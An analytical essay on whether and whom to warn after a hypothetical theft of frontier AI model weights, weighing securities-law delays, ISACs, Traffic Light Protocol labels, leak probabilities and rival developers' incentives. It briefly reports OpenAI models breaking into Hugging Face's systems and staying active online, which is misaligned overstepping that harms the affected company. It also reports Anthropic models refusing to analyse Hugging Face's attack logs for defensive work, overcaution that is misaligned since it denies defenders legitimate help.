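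A long window is also little help to defenders who work slowly. In one of Commey's examples, selected defenders get a year's head start but take two years on average to put protection in place, while attackers need three months on average to find an equivalent model. The defenders' chance of finishing in time is about 11%. Planned delays can be much shorter than a year. In August 2026 Z.ai announced that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is less than half the time the hospital network needs.

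The lead-time model assumes that a defender does nothing until someone tells it about the theft, which probably overstates the benefit of a warning. AISI already describes the open-weight lag as time to prepare, and a hospital that has begun to do so will be partly ready when a theft happens. The theft means that the hospital must be ready immediately instead of in about six months.

### Whether a bare warning is enough

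The weakest premise is that defenders who hear of the theft will know what to do. A hospital group that learns only that someone may have stolen a dangerous model cannot tell which of its systems the model could break into. It might hold some meetings and wait for more information without starting the 30 days of useful work.

The Hugging Face intrusion suggests that a late notice with little detail can add little. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on the weekend of 11 July 2026, and OpenAI reportedly took ten days to tell the company whose models were responsible (James, 2026, *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face its models were behind*). By then Hugging Face had found and studied the intrusion, and had announced it on 16 July. A call on the first day might have been more useful, since the models were reportedly active on the open internet for several days.

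Hugging Face also had trouble finding a model to analyse the attack logs. Anthropic's models refused, according to James. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the logs from leaving the company (Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026)). It later argued that defenders in this position need nearly the best models "within hours or even minutes", and that applying for vetted access takes too long (Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026)). Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in making this argument, but it did need to have the logs analysed.

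Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had access to a frontier model before any attack. After it began using Claude Mythos Preview, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) attributes part of the increase to its engineers' better techniques for directing such models. If Mozilla had heard only that a state had stolen Mythos Preview, it would have had a strong motive to look for bugs but no faster way to find them.

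A theft also weakens the usual reason for keeping a dangerous model from defenders. Commey argues that withholding a model takes nothing away from a state that already holds an equivalent, perhaps by theft, so the case for withholding has to rest on misuse by others and on the permanence of a release. Commey is comparing restriction with open release, but a developer could instead let selected software makers use the model through its own service. This would reduce both risks, because the developer could monitor those users and cut them off. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes an early-warning system with a similar step, in which developers help governments use a dangerous model to find critical vulnerabilities.

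A short warning can help defenders who don't have access to the model, if each recipient gets the right facts. In the invented case, the developer's tests have already found flaws in widely used software, and it could report each flaw to the company that can fix it. It could tell synthesis firms what kind of pathogen work the model helps with, without repeating the model's answers. Network defenders would want the intruder's tools and the addresses of the servers that received the data. Those addresses are probably the most useful thing the developer could give anyone hunting the same intruder, but they are also what the investigators most want to keep secret.

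## The case for telling only the government

In the invented case, the hospital's security team would use the server addresses to block the intruder, while the investigators want the intruder to keep using those servers. People who would tell only the government side with the investigators. They argue that a government can sometimes do things about a theft that no hospital can, such as seizing the stolen file or finding out what the thief plans to do with it, and that it loses these chances once many people know. The arguments come mostly from disputes over ordinary cyber incidents, in which investigators, intelligence agencies and company lawyers often ask to delay disclosure.

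### What a warning could cost

An intruder who learns that the developer has noticed the theft can move the stolen file and wipe the servers. The Department of Justice's 2023 guidelines allow companies to delay announcing a cyber incident for this reason, when the government is ready to seize an intruder's equipment or make an arrest and publicity would endanger the operation. A seizure could be unusually valuable in the case of model weights, because seizing the only stolen copy would end the danger. However, a private warning to defenders would alert the intruder only if somebody leaked it or the defenders' behaviour revealed it, for instance if a hundred hospitals blocked the same internet addresses on the same afternoon.

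Intelligence agencies also have to protect their sources and methods. If an agency learned of the theft from a spy inside the thief's intelligence service, a warning could expose the spy. Losing the spy might hurt defenders too, since no one else may be able to tell them when an attack is coming. The guidelines treat this risk as higher when the company heard of the incident only from the government. In the invented case, the developer's own engineer noticed the transfers, so a warning based on the company's records would not expose a spy.

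An agency can often share a conclusion drawn from secret information without revealing the source. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, whose main worry is China stealing unreleased models, wants agencies to share what they learn with industry quickly, through both classified and unclassified channels, and points to a programme that already gives infrastructure companies classified briefings. But leaving the source out of a warning does not protect that source if only a spy could have known about the theft.

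Prosecutors worry that details in a warning can show a suspect what evidence exists, and that an employee who helped the intruder might flee or destroy records. This matters less when the thief is a foreign intelligence officer, who is unlikely to stand trial. Diplomats may want time to agree on sanctions with allies before the thief's government prepares its denial. But a warning to hospitals need not name the thief, and officials do not always prefer secrecy. In September 2026, three US agencies publicly accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation, as eSecurity Planet reported.

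Company lawyers add that a developer will report less if more people will see its report. On day 1 of the invented case, nobody can prove that the encrypted data were the weights. The developer's lawyers can risk describing the worst plausible case to one government office, but they have a reason to wait for proof, which may never come, if the report may reach hundreds of hospitals and then the press.

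In SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), five banking and securities associations make a similar argument about cyber incidents in general. Early public statements commit a company to an account before it knows the facts. Plaintiffs can then use those statements in lawsuits, and insurers can use them to refuse claims. The associations note that Congress included confidentiality and liability protection in a separate law on reporting attacks on critical infrastructure, to encourage prompt, candid reports. Criminals have also exploited the duty to disclose. SIFMA's *Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) cites the ransomware group AlphV, which in 2023 complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) that one of its victims had not disclosed the breach.

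Yet the associations do not argue that reports should stop at the government. They object to rapid public filings partly because agencies then have too little time to send other companies the technical traces of an attack before the filing alerts the attacker. Their petition describes confidential reporting as a way to "warn potential victims". An agency could warn hospitals and still protect candour by leaving out the developer's name, and Congress could keep the report out of most lawsuits, as Moran's bill would. The name would be hard to keep secret, though, because few companies train frontier models and reporters would soon start guessing.

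### How securities law limits silence

The SEC's rule on cyber incidents is the most detailed American attempt to balance secrecy against public disclosure. A listed company must announce an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would want to know about it. The period starts with that decision, not with the discovery of the incident. The company must describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely impact, but may leave out technical details that would hamper its response.

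The Attorney General can allow three delays, of up to 30, 30 and 60 days. A risk to public safety can justify the first two, but the third requires a risk to national security. After that, only the SEC can allow more time, through a special order.

Under the guidelines, officials must ask whether disclosing the incident would itself be dangerous. A stolen model that helps with pathogen work is obviously dangerous, but that alone is no reason to keep the theft secret. The Department of Justice thinks disclosure poses a threat much less often than the incident itself does, and that prompt disclosure often benefits public safety and national security.

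Officials can order a delay to protect sources and planned operations. They can also order one when an announcement would undermine repairs to critical systems, expose sensitive government information to further attack, or draw other attackers to a flaw with no known fix. A delay can cover part of the information, so a company might have to say when an intrusion happened but not what the intruder took. If the agency that asked for the delay later decides that the risk has passed, it must tell the department at once.

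A company that has requested a delay must still file if the Attorney General has not answered when the four business days run out, according to the law firm Skadden (2023). Another law firm, Crowell & Moring, warns in *FBI Offers Pathway to Request Delay of SEC Cybersecurity Incident Disclosures* that the FBI will not process a request unless it arrives immediately after the company determines that it must disclose. The banking and securities associations find the delay provision too narrow and too hard to use in the middle of an attack, and want the SEC to repeal the disclosure requirement. One expert replies in American Banker's *Banks fight to scrap an SEC cyberattack rule* that the banks treat confidential sharing and public disclosure as substitutes when the two can work together.

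For a stolen model, the rule's most useful feature is that the delay expires automatically. Investigators who want a longer delay have to go back and justify it, so defenders don't have to prove that they should be told. But the rule covers only the announcement to investors and does not require a company to warn software makers or hospitals directly.

### What AT&T's delay achieved

AT&T learned on 19 April 2024 that intruders had taken records of its customers' calls and texts. The records covered about 110 million people, according to KrebsOnSecurity (2024). AT&T told the public on 12 July, 84 days later. The Department of Justice had approved a delay in public disclosure on 9 May and another on 5 June, according to AT&T's filing, reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024).

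The FBI had a good reason to want time, because the stolen records could show which informants had been in touch with which agents, though not what people had said. Fortune's *FBI has warned agents it believes hackers stole their call logs* (2025) reports that the bureau used the delay to identify informants who had called or texted agents on AT&T phones. In June its leaders warned agents across the country and reminded some of them to contact informants only by approved clandestine methods. The hackers were threatening to sell the data, and an early announcement might have shown buyers how valuable it was.

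This is probably the best documented example of an approved delay protecting people. It is also an example of a prompt warning that helped, because the FBI was itself one of the organisations in danger and used the early notice to protect its people. The other customers in the same files heard nothing until July. A journalist whose call records could reveal a confidential source could have taken much the same precautions as an FBI agent, but did not know they were needed.

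The case also complicates the claim that these delays affect only investors. KrebsOnSecurity reports that the FBI confirmed asking AT&T to delay notifying affected customers, although the FBI statement it quotes mentions only public reporting under the SEC rule. Delaying one may have meant delaying the other in practice, since nobody can privately notify 110 million people. But a developer could privately warn 20 software makers of a weight theft while an order delayed the public announcement.

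The investigation also continued after the announcement. The authorities had already detained at least one person by 12 July. Prosecutors charged two men in October, and in December the authorities arrested a US soldier whom an analyst linked to threats to leak the AT&T data, according to Fortune. It is impossible to know whether an earlier announcement would have let any of them escape. These suspects were alleged criminals whom the police could reach, and AT&T had paid to have the data erased, according to a person familiar with the negotiations. Arrests and payments would be of little use against a foreign intelligence service that wanted to keep a model.

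The hackers used stolen passwords to enter the accounts of as many as 165 customers of the data company Snowflake, including AT&T. The accounts had no second login check. Snowflake described the campaign publicly in June, at least six weeks after AT&T discovered the breach. A private message in April telling the other customers to turn on the second check would not have exposed any informants. The Fortune article mentions no such message, but someone may have sent one.

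### How agencies decide whether to reveal software flaws

US agencies sometimes find flaws in commercial software that its maker does not know about. An agency can use such a flaw for spying, or tell the maker, who can then fix it for everyone. The government decides which to do through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process ("equities" are the interests of the agencies involved), whose charter the White House published in November 2017.

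The National Security Council runs the process. After an agency submits a flaw and recommends whether to reveal it, the other agencies have five business days to state an interest and take a position. An Equities Review Board then ratifies the consensus or votes, according to the law firm Wiley's *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws*. The charter gives seats to the CIA and the Defense Department, which includes the National Security Agency (NSA). It also gives seats to departments with defensive or commercial duties, such as Homeland Security, Energy, Treasury and Commerce, but not to private companies.

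The charter groups the considerations under defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with foreign partners. Officials must consider, among other things, how widely the product is used and how likely attackers are to discover the flaw themselves. They must therefore weigh how silence would harm outsiders, which the test for delaying a securities filing does not expressly require.

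Critics doubt that the balance is fair. A commentator in International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* objected that a board without commercial or international members prevents outside oversight, and that flaws shared by foreign partners fall outside the process. Mozilla complained that the rules for exceptions are classified, and wanted the White House or Congress to require agencies to submit every flaw. As a software maker, Mozilla would benefit from hearing about more flaws, but its point about exceptions is hard to answer while they remain secret.

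The process covers software flaws, not stolen models, but it could matter for the flaws that the hypothetical developer's model has found. If the developer reports those flaws only to the government, agencies may want to keep some of them secret for their own use. The theft weakens the case for secrecy, because the thief probably now has a model that can find the same flaws. Agencies sometimes disclose a flaw after losing control of it, as the NSA reportedly did when it warned Microsoft about one that a stolen NSA tool exploited. The process binds only agencies, so the developer can also report the flaws directly without waiting for them.

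If the process were used to decide whether to reveal a theft, its infrequent reviews would be a serious defect. Under the charter, the board reconsiders a decision to keep a flaw secret only once a year. If open models catch up with a stolen one in about six and a half months, the first review would come too late for a warning to help.

### Delay clauses in breach laws

State breach laws require companies to notify people whose personal data was taken, and most let law enforcement delay the notice. The banking and securities associations regard the delay mechanism in the SEC rule as "substantially narrower" than these state clauses. California's clause, for example, allows a delay if a law enforcement agency decides that notice would impede a criminal investigation, and it sets no maximum length. The agency does not have to weigh the danger to people who have not yet been notified.

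Federal rules on health data are stricter about how officials request a delay. An oral request allows a hospital to delay notifying its patients for no more than 30 days. A longer delay requires a written statement that specifies how long it will last. This is a modest safeguard against informal requests causing indefinite delays.

Model weights are not personal data, so neither set of rules would normally apply to their theft. But the rules show that the delays such clauses allow are not always short, and that a developer asked to keep quiet has good reason to insist on a written request with an end date.

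### Sixty days in the invented case

Suppose the developer is listed on a US stock exchange, day 0 is a Monday, and the company decides on day 3 that the theft is material. It must announce the theft by day 9 unless the Attorney General, or an official acting for the Attorney General, approves a delay before then. The FBI would assess the request for a delay and pass it to the Department of Justice, which would decide at its sole discretion, after consulting agencies such as CISA if it thought this appropriate.

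The investigators would have to show that the announcement itself posed a substantial risk to national security or public safety. They would have a strong case if they were ready to seize the servers. If they only wanted to keep watching, they would probably have to argue that an announcement would reveal sensitive information about national security or law enforcement. That argument might succeed, but to get a second delay they would have to make it again at least five business days before the first expired.

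The first delay could last until day 39 and the second until day 69, enough to cover the 60 days the investigators want. With a third delay, the public might hear nothing until day 129. If the thief first used the model on day 40, the attack would come one day into the second delay. A hospital would have no say in any of these decisions. The department might consult the federal health department, but if it misjudged the risk, hospitals and their patients would suffer most of the harm.

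A developer with no publicly traded securities would not owe investors this announcement, so the Attorney General would have nothing to postpone. Investigators could ask the developer to stay silent, and the developer could refuse. If it agreed, no official would have to renew the delay.

Sixty days of silence could still protect hospitals better than a warning if it gave investigators a good enough chance of destroying every copy. Let *p* be the chance that they do so before anyone misuses the model, and assume that a warning would reduce that chance to zero. As calculated earlier for the 195-day window, a hospital network that needs 30 days to prepare is protected for 83% of the window if it hears on day 3, and 52% if it hears on day 63. With *s* again standing for the share of the harm that its preparations would prevent, silence leaves less expected harm when:

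*p* > 0.31*s* / (1 − 0.52*s*)

*p* has to be more than about 7% if the preparations would prevent a fifth of the harm, and more than about 21% if they would prevent half. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger when defenders can do less with a warning. But *p* may not reach even 7% if the thief is a state that has had three weeks to make more copies. An arrest would not count towards *p*, and intelligence about the thief's plans would help hospitals only if officials passed it on in time.

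The formula also leaves out a middle option. On day 3, the developer could tell software makers about the flaws its model had found in their products, as security researchers routinely do, without mentioning a theft. The investigators would lose very little, and the software makers could start work 60 days sooner. They would not know why the fixes were so urgent, but the developer could offer engineers to help.

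The server addresses are harder to share quietly. An agency could include them without explanation in a longer list of suspicious addresses, but an intruder who saw the list would recognize them and know they had been discovered.

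## The case for telling a limited circle

People who favour a limited circle would send each fact about a theft only to the defenders who can act on it, under agreed rules about passing it on. In the invented case, a DNA-synthesis firm would hear about the pathogen work but not the server addresses. They accept that hospitals need time to prepare and that publicity can ruin an investigation, and they think careful sharing can deal with both problems. This works only if members keep the secret and the circle includes the people who could do most with the information.

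### How an ISAC sends a warning

Companies have exchanged confidential warnings about hackers for more than 25 years, largely through Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, or ISACs. ISACs usually serve one industry each, such as water, finance or healthcare, and most are private bodies that depend on membership fees.

A warning often starts with a report from a member, who can usually stay anonymous. The ISAC's analysts remove details that would identify the victim and compare the technical traces with what other members have seen. They then write an alert with recommended steps and a label that limits further sharing. They send it by email, through a members' website or as data that security equipment can read. Members who find the same traces in their networks write back, and the analysts send an update. The US government runs a similar exchange, Automated Indicator Sharing, which passes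 traces such as malicious web addresses from machine to machine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

Removing the victim's name does less to hide its identity after a weight theft, because so few companies train frontier models. Health-ISAC, the healthcare industry's information-sharing centre, could leave out the theft and tell hospitals to update certain software within two days, but the hospitals would then have less reason to hurry. Its analysts also could not check much of the developer's account. They could ask hospitals to search their records for the intruder's network addresses, but could not find out whether the encrypted data were the weights.

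The label on an alert normally comes from the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP). FIRST, an international association of teams that respond to cyber incidents, published the current version in 2022. The last column of the table below shows how the developer might use each label.

| Label | Whom the recipient may tell | Possible use in the invented case |
|---|---|---|
| TLP:RED | Nobody else | The server addresses, given to a few named people |
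| TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Colleagues who need to know | The flaws in one company's product, sent to that company |
| TLP:AMBER | Colleagues and clients who need to know | Advice to security firms that protect small hospitals |
| TLP:GREEN | Other defenders in the same community, but not through public channels | A general warning to install updates faster |
| TLP:CLEAR | Anyone | A public announcement |

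The sender chooses the label, and recipients must ask the sender before sharing more widely. Someone who ignores a label may lose the sender's trust or their place in the group, but would normally face a legal penalty only under a separate contract or law.

A strict label can also make a warning harder to use. A hospital's security chief who receives a TLP:RED message cannot explain to the technicians why they should work all weekend, or to the board why it should shut down a system. TLP:AMBER allows the chief to tell them, but each additional person who knows could leak the warning.

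### Secret briefings and unclassified extracts

An intelligence agency that knows about a theft is bound by its own secrecy rules, but it can brief industry staff who hold security clearances. A government agency sponsors an employee of, say, a power company, and investigators check the employee's background. Once cleared, the employee can attend briefings in a secure room. The checks can take months, so this works only for people who were cleared before the theft, unless officials speed up the process in an emergency. In 2013 the FBI gave bank security staff one-day clearances so that they could join a secret video briefing about attacks on their banks' websites.

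Cleared staff cannot repeat what they hear in a classified briefing, even to the colleagues who would act on it. Such a briefing is probably most useful for persuading a few senior people to spend money or accept downtime without giving others their full reasons.

The alternative is an unclassified extract. Intelligence analysts often add a "tear line" to a secret report and put below it a version that omits the sources and can go to people without clearances. In the invented case, they might use this version to tell network operators that a foreign state probably has an AI model that can turn new security fixes into attacks within hours, and that they should install fixes within two days. The 2015 law on sharing threat information requires agencies to have procedures for both classified and unclassified sharing. The Congressional Research Service explains that the automated exchange can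 carry a trace that came from a secret operation if the trace itself is unclassified.

### Which channels exist

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC). It gave the job to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, an official at the US cyber agency CISA said the AI-ISAC was still a "pre-decisional memo" with no launch date that he knew of (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). It does not appear to have opened since. Officials were worried about duplicating the work of private groups, and *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, from the information technology industry's own centre (IT-ISAC), made much the same point.

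The White House created a different channel, Gold Eagle, in July 2026. It is a clearing house that pools and ranks software flaws and coordinates fixes across critical infrastructure (Stanciuc, *Gold Eagle*, 2026). It brings AI developers together with providers of essential services (Claims Journal, *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). The developer in the invented case could plausibly give Gold Eagle its list of flaws on day 3 without mentioning the theft. But a clearing house for software flaws does not help a DNA-synthesis firm, and it is not an obvious place to report stolen weights.

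Companies also want legal protection before they share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets them exchange threat information with one another and with the government. It shields them from lawsuits and antitrust liability for doing so, and exempts what they share from public-records laws. As of 5 December 2026, the act is set to expire on 11 December unless Congress renews it.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 expired on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it on 12 November (McDonald Hopkins, *The uncertain future of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015*). In February 2026 Congress extended it to the end of September, and a stopgap funding bill then extended it to 11 December (DiMolfetta (2026), *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). The House version of the annual defence bill would renew the act for ten years.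 The Senate version would not, and Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the Senate's homeland security committee, opposes a long renewal without new limits on the agency CISA, which he accuses of threatening free speech (Starks (2026), *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*).

During the 2025 lapse, some companies said they would keep sharing and others would not say whether they would, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) argues that the repeated lapses make it hard for companies to plan around the act. If the hypothetical theft came to light on 5 December, the developer's lawyers would have six days of certain protection, and they might well advise sending every warning in that time.

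The act probably covers part of what the developer would want to send, though it does not specifically address AI. Its definition of a threat indicator includes software vulnerabilities, the potential harm from an incident and a description of the information taken, so it seems to cover a message that someone has copied model weights. But the sharing must serve a cybersecurity purpose. A warning to a DNA-synthesis firm about pathogen work does not protect a computer system, so the act probably would not protect the developer for sending it.

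Group discussions have lost some protection too. ANCHOR-CI, the Department of Homeland Security's new council for talks with industry, lacks the liability protection its predecessor offered, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Health-ISAC's chief security officer said industry leaders had counted on that protection to speak candidly. On 12 November the White House's AI task force discussed how to get operators to report attacks without fear of legal consequences, but adopted no new rule (EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026)).

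### A clearing house for dangerous capabilities

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* contains the most detailed plan for a limited circle built around AI. "Dual-use" capabilities can serve both attack and defence. Under the plan, finders, such as developers and outside testers, discover that a model has a dangerous capability and report it to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The coordinator sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, in working groups led by the agency that knows the field, such as the health department for biological weapons and CISA for cyberattacks.

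The paper estimates that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Reports would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, because a thief could use them to build a competing system. The coordinator would receive some other details but not pass them on. These limits are partly meant to reassure companies, which told the researchers they feared leaks from organisations with poor security.

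In the paper's cyber example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer reports this to the coordinator, which tells CISA. CISA verifies the test results and alerts the National Security Council. Federal agencies then work with the developer to find flaws in several industries and get them fixed. A year later, a hostile state develops a similar model and attacks, but with minimal effect.

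After a theft, that year would no longer be available, so CISA could not verify the tests before others heard about them. The coordinator would have to send a provisional warning within hours and correct it later. The form would need new entries for what the thief took, how certain the developer is and what traces the intruder left. Cloud providers would need the size and digital fingerprint of the stolen file. Private defenders would have to be in the working groups from the start, because the paper's proposed members are nearly all government offices. The developer should not send any of this by its usual email, because the intruder may still be reading it.

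The plan would help most if the coordinator had a report on the model's capabilities before the theft. It would then know which software makers and synthesis firms to call, and those companies might have started work. The developer's theft notice could be little more than the earlier report's number and a statement that someone else may now have the model. But the coordinator would hold a list of the most dangerous models and what they can do, which would make it an attractive target for the same thief.

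The paper argues for a government coordinator rather than an ISAC because the information affects national security and needs strong protection. It also cautions that an ISAC covering every kind of AI risk could receive too many reports to act quickly. Both points are reasonable, but a government office may be slower to call a private company than an ISAC that works with that company every week. The coordinator could handle the secret details and let existing ISACs deliver the advice.

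### Whether the circle would hold

Suppose each person who knows about the theft has a chance *p* of letting it out during the 60 days of silence, and that these chances are independent. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Nobody has measured *p* for a warning like this, so the table uses three assumed values.

| People who know | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 0.5% | *p* = 2% |
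|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 20 | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 200 | 18% | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The chance of a leak depends on how many people know, not how many organisations. If 20 software makers each name one contact, 20 people know, and at the middle value of *p* the chance of a leak is 10%. If each contact then tells nine colleagues, 200 people know and the chance rises to 63%.

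The earlier comparison between a warning and 60 days of silence assumed that a warning would always ruin the investigators' chance of destroying every copy. A warning to a limited circle ruins it only if the warning leaks. Let *c* be the investigators' chance of success if nothing leaks, *L* the chance of a leak, and *s* again the share of the harm that a defender's preparations would prevent. For a hospital network inside the circle that needs 30 days to prepare, silence is better only when:

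*c* > 0.31*s* / [(1 − 0.52*s*) − (1 − *L*)(1 − 0.83*s*)]

If preparations would prevent a fifth of the harm, the threshold is still 7% when a leak is certain. At the middle value of *p*, it is 11% for a circle of 200 people and 44% for a circle of 20. Investigators chasing a state that has had three weeks to make copies are very unlikely to have a 44% chance of success, so the argument for waiting is much weaker when the alternative is telling a small circle than when it is a broad warning. But the calculation covers only defenders inside the circle, and a hospital outside it would still not be told until day 63.

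The disclosure of Meltdown and Spectre shows how a secret shared with a limited circle can get out early. These flaws in computer processors let a malicious program read data it should not have been able to see. Google's researchers told the chip makers Intel, AMD and Arm in June 2017, and the companies involved agreed to announce the flaws together on 9 January 2018. Meanwhile, programmers had to prepare a fix for Linux, an operating system whose code anyone can read. Outsiders noticed a large, hurried change that would slow computers down, and an AMD engineer strongly hinted at the cause when he explained publicly why his company's chips did not need it. The Register, a technology news site, reported a serious flaw on 2 January, and the companies published the details the next day, six days early.

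That circle had kept the secret for seven months. If 500 people knew (an invented number) and the secret had an even chance of lasting that long, each of them had only about a 0.14% chance of leaking it. But the formula covers only leaks from insiders, and this secret got out because outsiders worked it out from the repairs. The same could happen after a weight theft if several software makers released unusual numbers of urgent fixes. They could blame the rush on AI tools, which now find enough bugs to make the excuse believable.

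The case of SharePoint, Microsoft's software for storing and sharing documents within organisations, is more worrying. A researcher demonstrated an attack on it at a hacking contest in May 2025, and Microsoft released fixes on 8 July. Attackers had begun trying to exploit the flaws by 7 July, and they went on to break into hundreds of organisations, partly because the first fixes were incomplete. Microsoft blamed three groups based in China. Bloomberg reported that month that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak from its early-warning programme, which gives security vendors details of flaws shortly before the fixes come out. The timing is consistent with a leak, but the attackers might have found the flaws independently or learned something from the contest.

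According to Bloomberg, Microsoft later stopped giving sample attack code to vendors in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. Those vendors would instead get a general description when the fix came out. The same rule makes sense after a theft of model weights, because a member of the circle whose government is the suspected thief may have no legal way to keep the secret, however honest its staff are. Each software maker should also be told only about the flaws in its own products, because a leaked list of every flaw would help attackers who never had the stolen model.

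### Who gets left out

A limited circle protects its members first, and the people who choose the members can choose badly. In April 2026 Anthropic gave more than 40 technology firms and other institutions access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work, under the name Project Glasswing. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did*, citing Axios, reports that CISA, the agency that helps protect American infrastructure, had no access to the model. The National Security Agency was already using it. Outsiders who guessed the model's online location said they got in on the day Anthropic announced the project.

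A developer choosing whom to warn about a theft might well start from Glasswing's list of partners, although Glasswing gave them access to a model rather than news of a theft. Public agencies have been left out of other limited circles too. Intel told Congress that it had not informed the US government's cyber response team about Meltdown and Spectre before the news broke, although other technology companies had known for months. CISA was also absent from the White House's AI task force in the autumn of 2026, and experts said this could hamper the group's work with infrastructure operators (Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*). Jen Easterly, a former CISA director, wants the agency to work with AI developers to find and fix the worst flaws. Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) reports that some experts doubted how well CISA protected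 infrastructure even before the Trump administration cut it back.

Small organisations may be unable to use a warning even if they get one. Many local governments have fewer than five dedicated security staff, and they have had to take on more of their own defence since federal support for their ISAC changed, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). A rural hospital may belong to no ISAC and have nobody to read the alerts. But it probably pays an outside firm to run its computers, and under TLP:AMBER that firm could receive the warning and act on it for its clients. Adding a few people at one such firm to the circle could protect dozens of hospitals.

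Poorer countries are even less likely to hear from a circle organised by an American company and American agencies, although a stolen model works just as well against their hospitals. The developer could reduce the unfairness by telling software makers first, because customers in any country can install their fixes. It could also agree with the investigators on dates for widening the circle, for example to ISACs and foreign cyber agencies on day 14 and to everyone on day 63. Each step makes a leak more likely, but a leak should do less harm to the investigation by then. A clinic whose software is no longer supported by its maker will get no fix, and under this plan it would not learn for two months that it should disconnect the machine.

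## Whether rival AI developers would warn one another

If only a limited group is told about a theft, including other AI developers is awkward. They may be the thief's next targets, but they also compete with the victim.

### How a warning could stop a second theft

An intruder who has broken into one developer has good reason to try the same method on another. Frontier developers rent computers from the same few cloud companies and hire from the same small pool of engineers, so a method or a bribed contractor that worked against one may work against another. Attackers have already targeted several developers with distillation, which is training a model on a rival model's answers. According to NSA, CISA, and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), Moonshot AI alone drew on versions of Claude,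 GPT, Gemini and Grok. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Mahmood described distillation as one of several methods, alongside theft and espionage, that tend to escalate.

Suppose, in the invented case, that the same intruder began copying a second developer's weights a week before day 0, at the same pace. If the first developer warns the second on day 3, the second can look for maintenance accounts that send encrypted data out every night. It could find the transfer after 10 of the 21 nights, when the thief has less than half the file, which is not enough for a working model. If the first developer waits until day 63, the thief will have had the complete file since day 14.

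Stopping the second theft matters more if the second model is more capable than the first or if a different group is using the same method. Otherwise, the thief already has most of the second model's capabilities. The warning may also benefit the victim, since a rival that has seen the same tools might help identify the intruder.

### Why a victim might keep quiet

Most of the benefit of a warning about stolen weights goes to the victim's rivals. To give one, the victim has to admit a security failure to companies that want its customers and staff, and one of them may let the news slip. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* finds similar worries about sharing information on ordinary breaches. Firms fear antitrust or privacy claims and a fall in sales or share price, and they are reluctant to help competitors who give nothing back.

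Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled this problem with two firms that each decide how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. In the simplest version of the model, two firms that would each spend $10 million without sharing can get the same protection for about $6.7 million each if both must share half of what they learn. If one firm then stops sharing while the other continues, the first spends only $5 million and the second spends $10 million again. Sharing lets the other firm spend less on its own security, which leaves it with less knowledge to share in return. When firms choose freely, the only stable outcome is that neither shares, although enforced sharing would save both money.

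A theft warning needs a different calculation because it is a single urgent message and would probably make a rival spend more on security. Suppose that a warning costs the victim $10 million in reputational damage and legal risk and saves its rival $50 million in expected losses (both figures are invented). Developers A and B are equally likely to be the next victim, and each decides beforehand whether it would warn the other. The table shows their average gains per theft in millions of dollars, with A's first.

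| | B would warn | B would stay silent |
|---|---|---|
| A would warn | 20, 20 | −5, 25 |
| A would stay silent | 25, −5 | 0, 0 |

A is $5 million better off staying silent whatever B does, and B is in the same position. But if both stay silent, each misses the $20 million it would have gained if both had been willing to warn.

The prospect of further thefts can change the decision. Suppose that B will never warn A again if it finds out that A kept a theft quiet. A then has to compare the $10 million cost of a warning today with a gain of $20 million for each later theft. If *c* is the cost to the victim and *b* the saving to the rival, a warning pays when the number of further thefts that A expects is at least:

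2*c* / (*b* − *c*)

With these figures the threshold is 0.5, so A should warn B if A thinks there is at least an even chance of another theft. This assumes that B would find out about A's silence, but B might not if the theft stayed secret.

A might also profit if B were robbed, for instance by winning B's worried customers. Gordon and colleagues deliberately left such profits out of their model, because the profits alone would be reason enough not to share. In the formula above, these profits would add to *c*.

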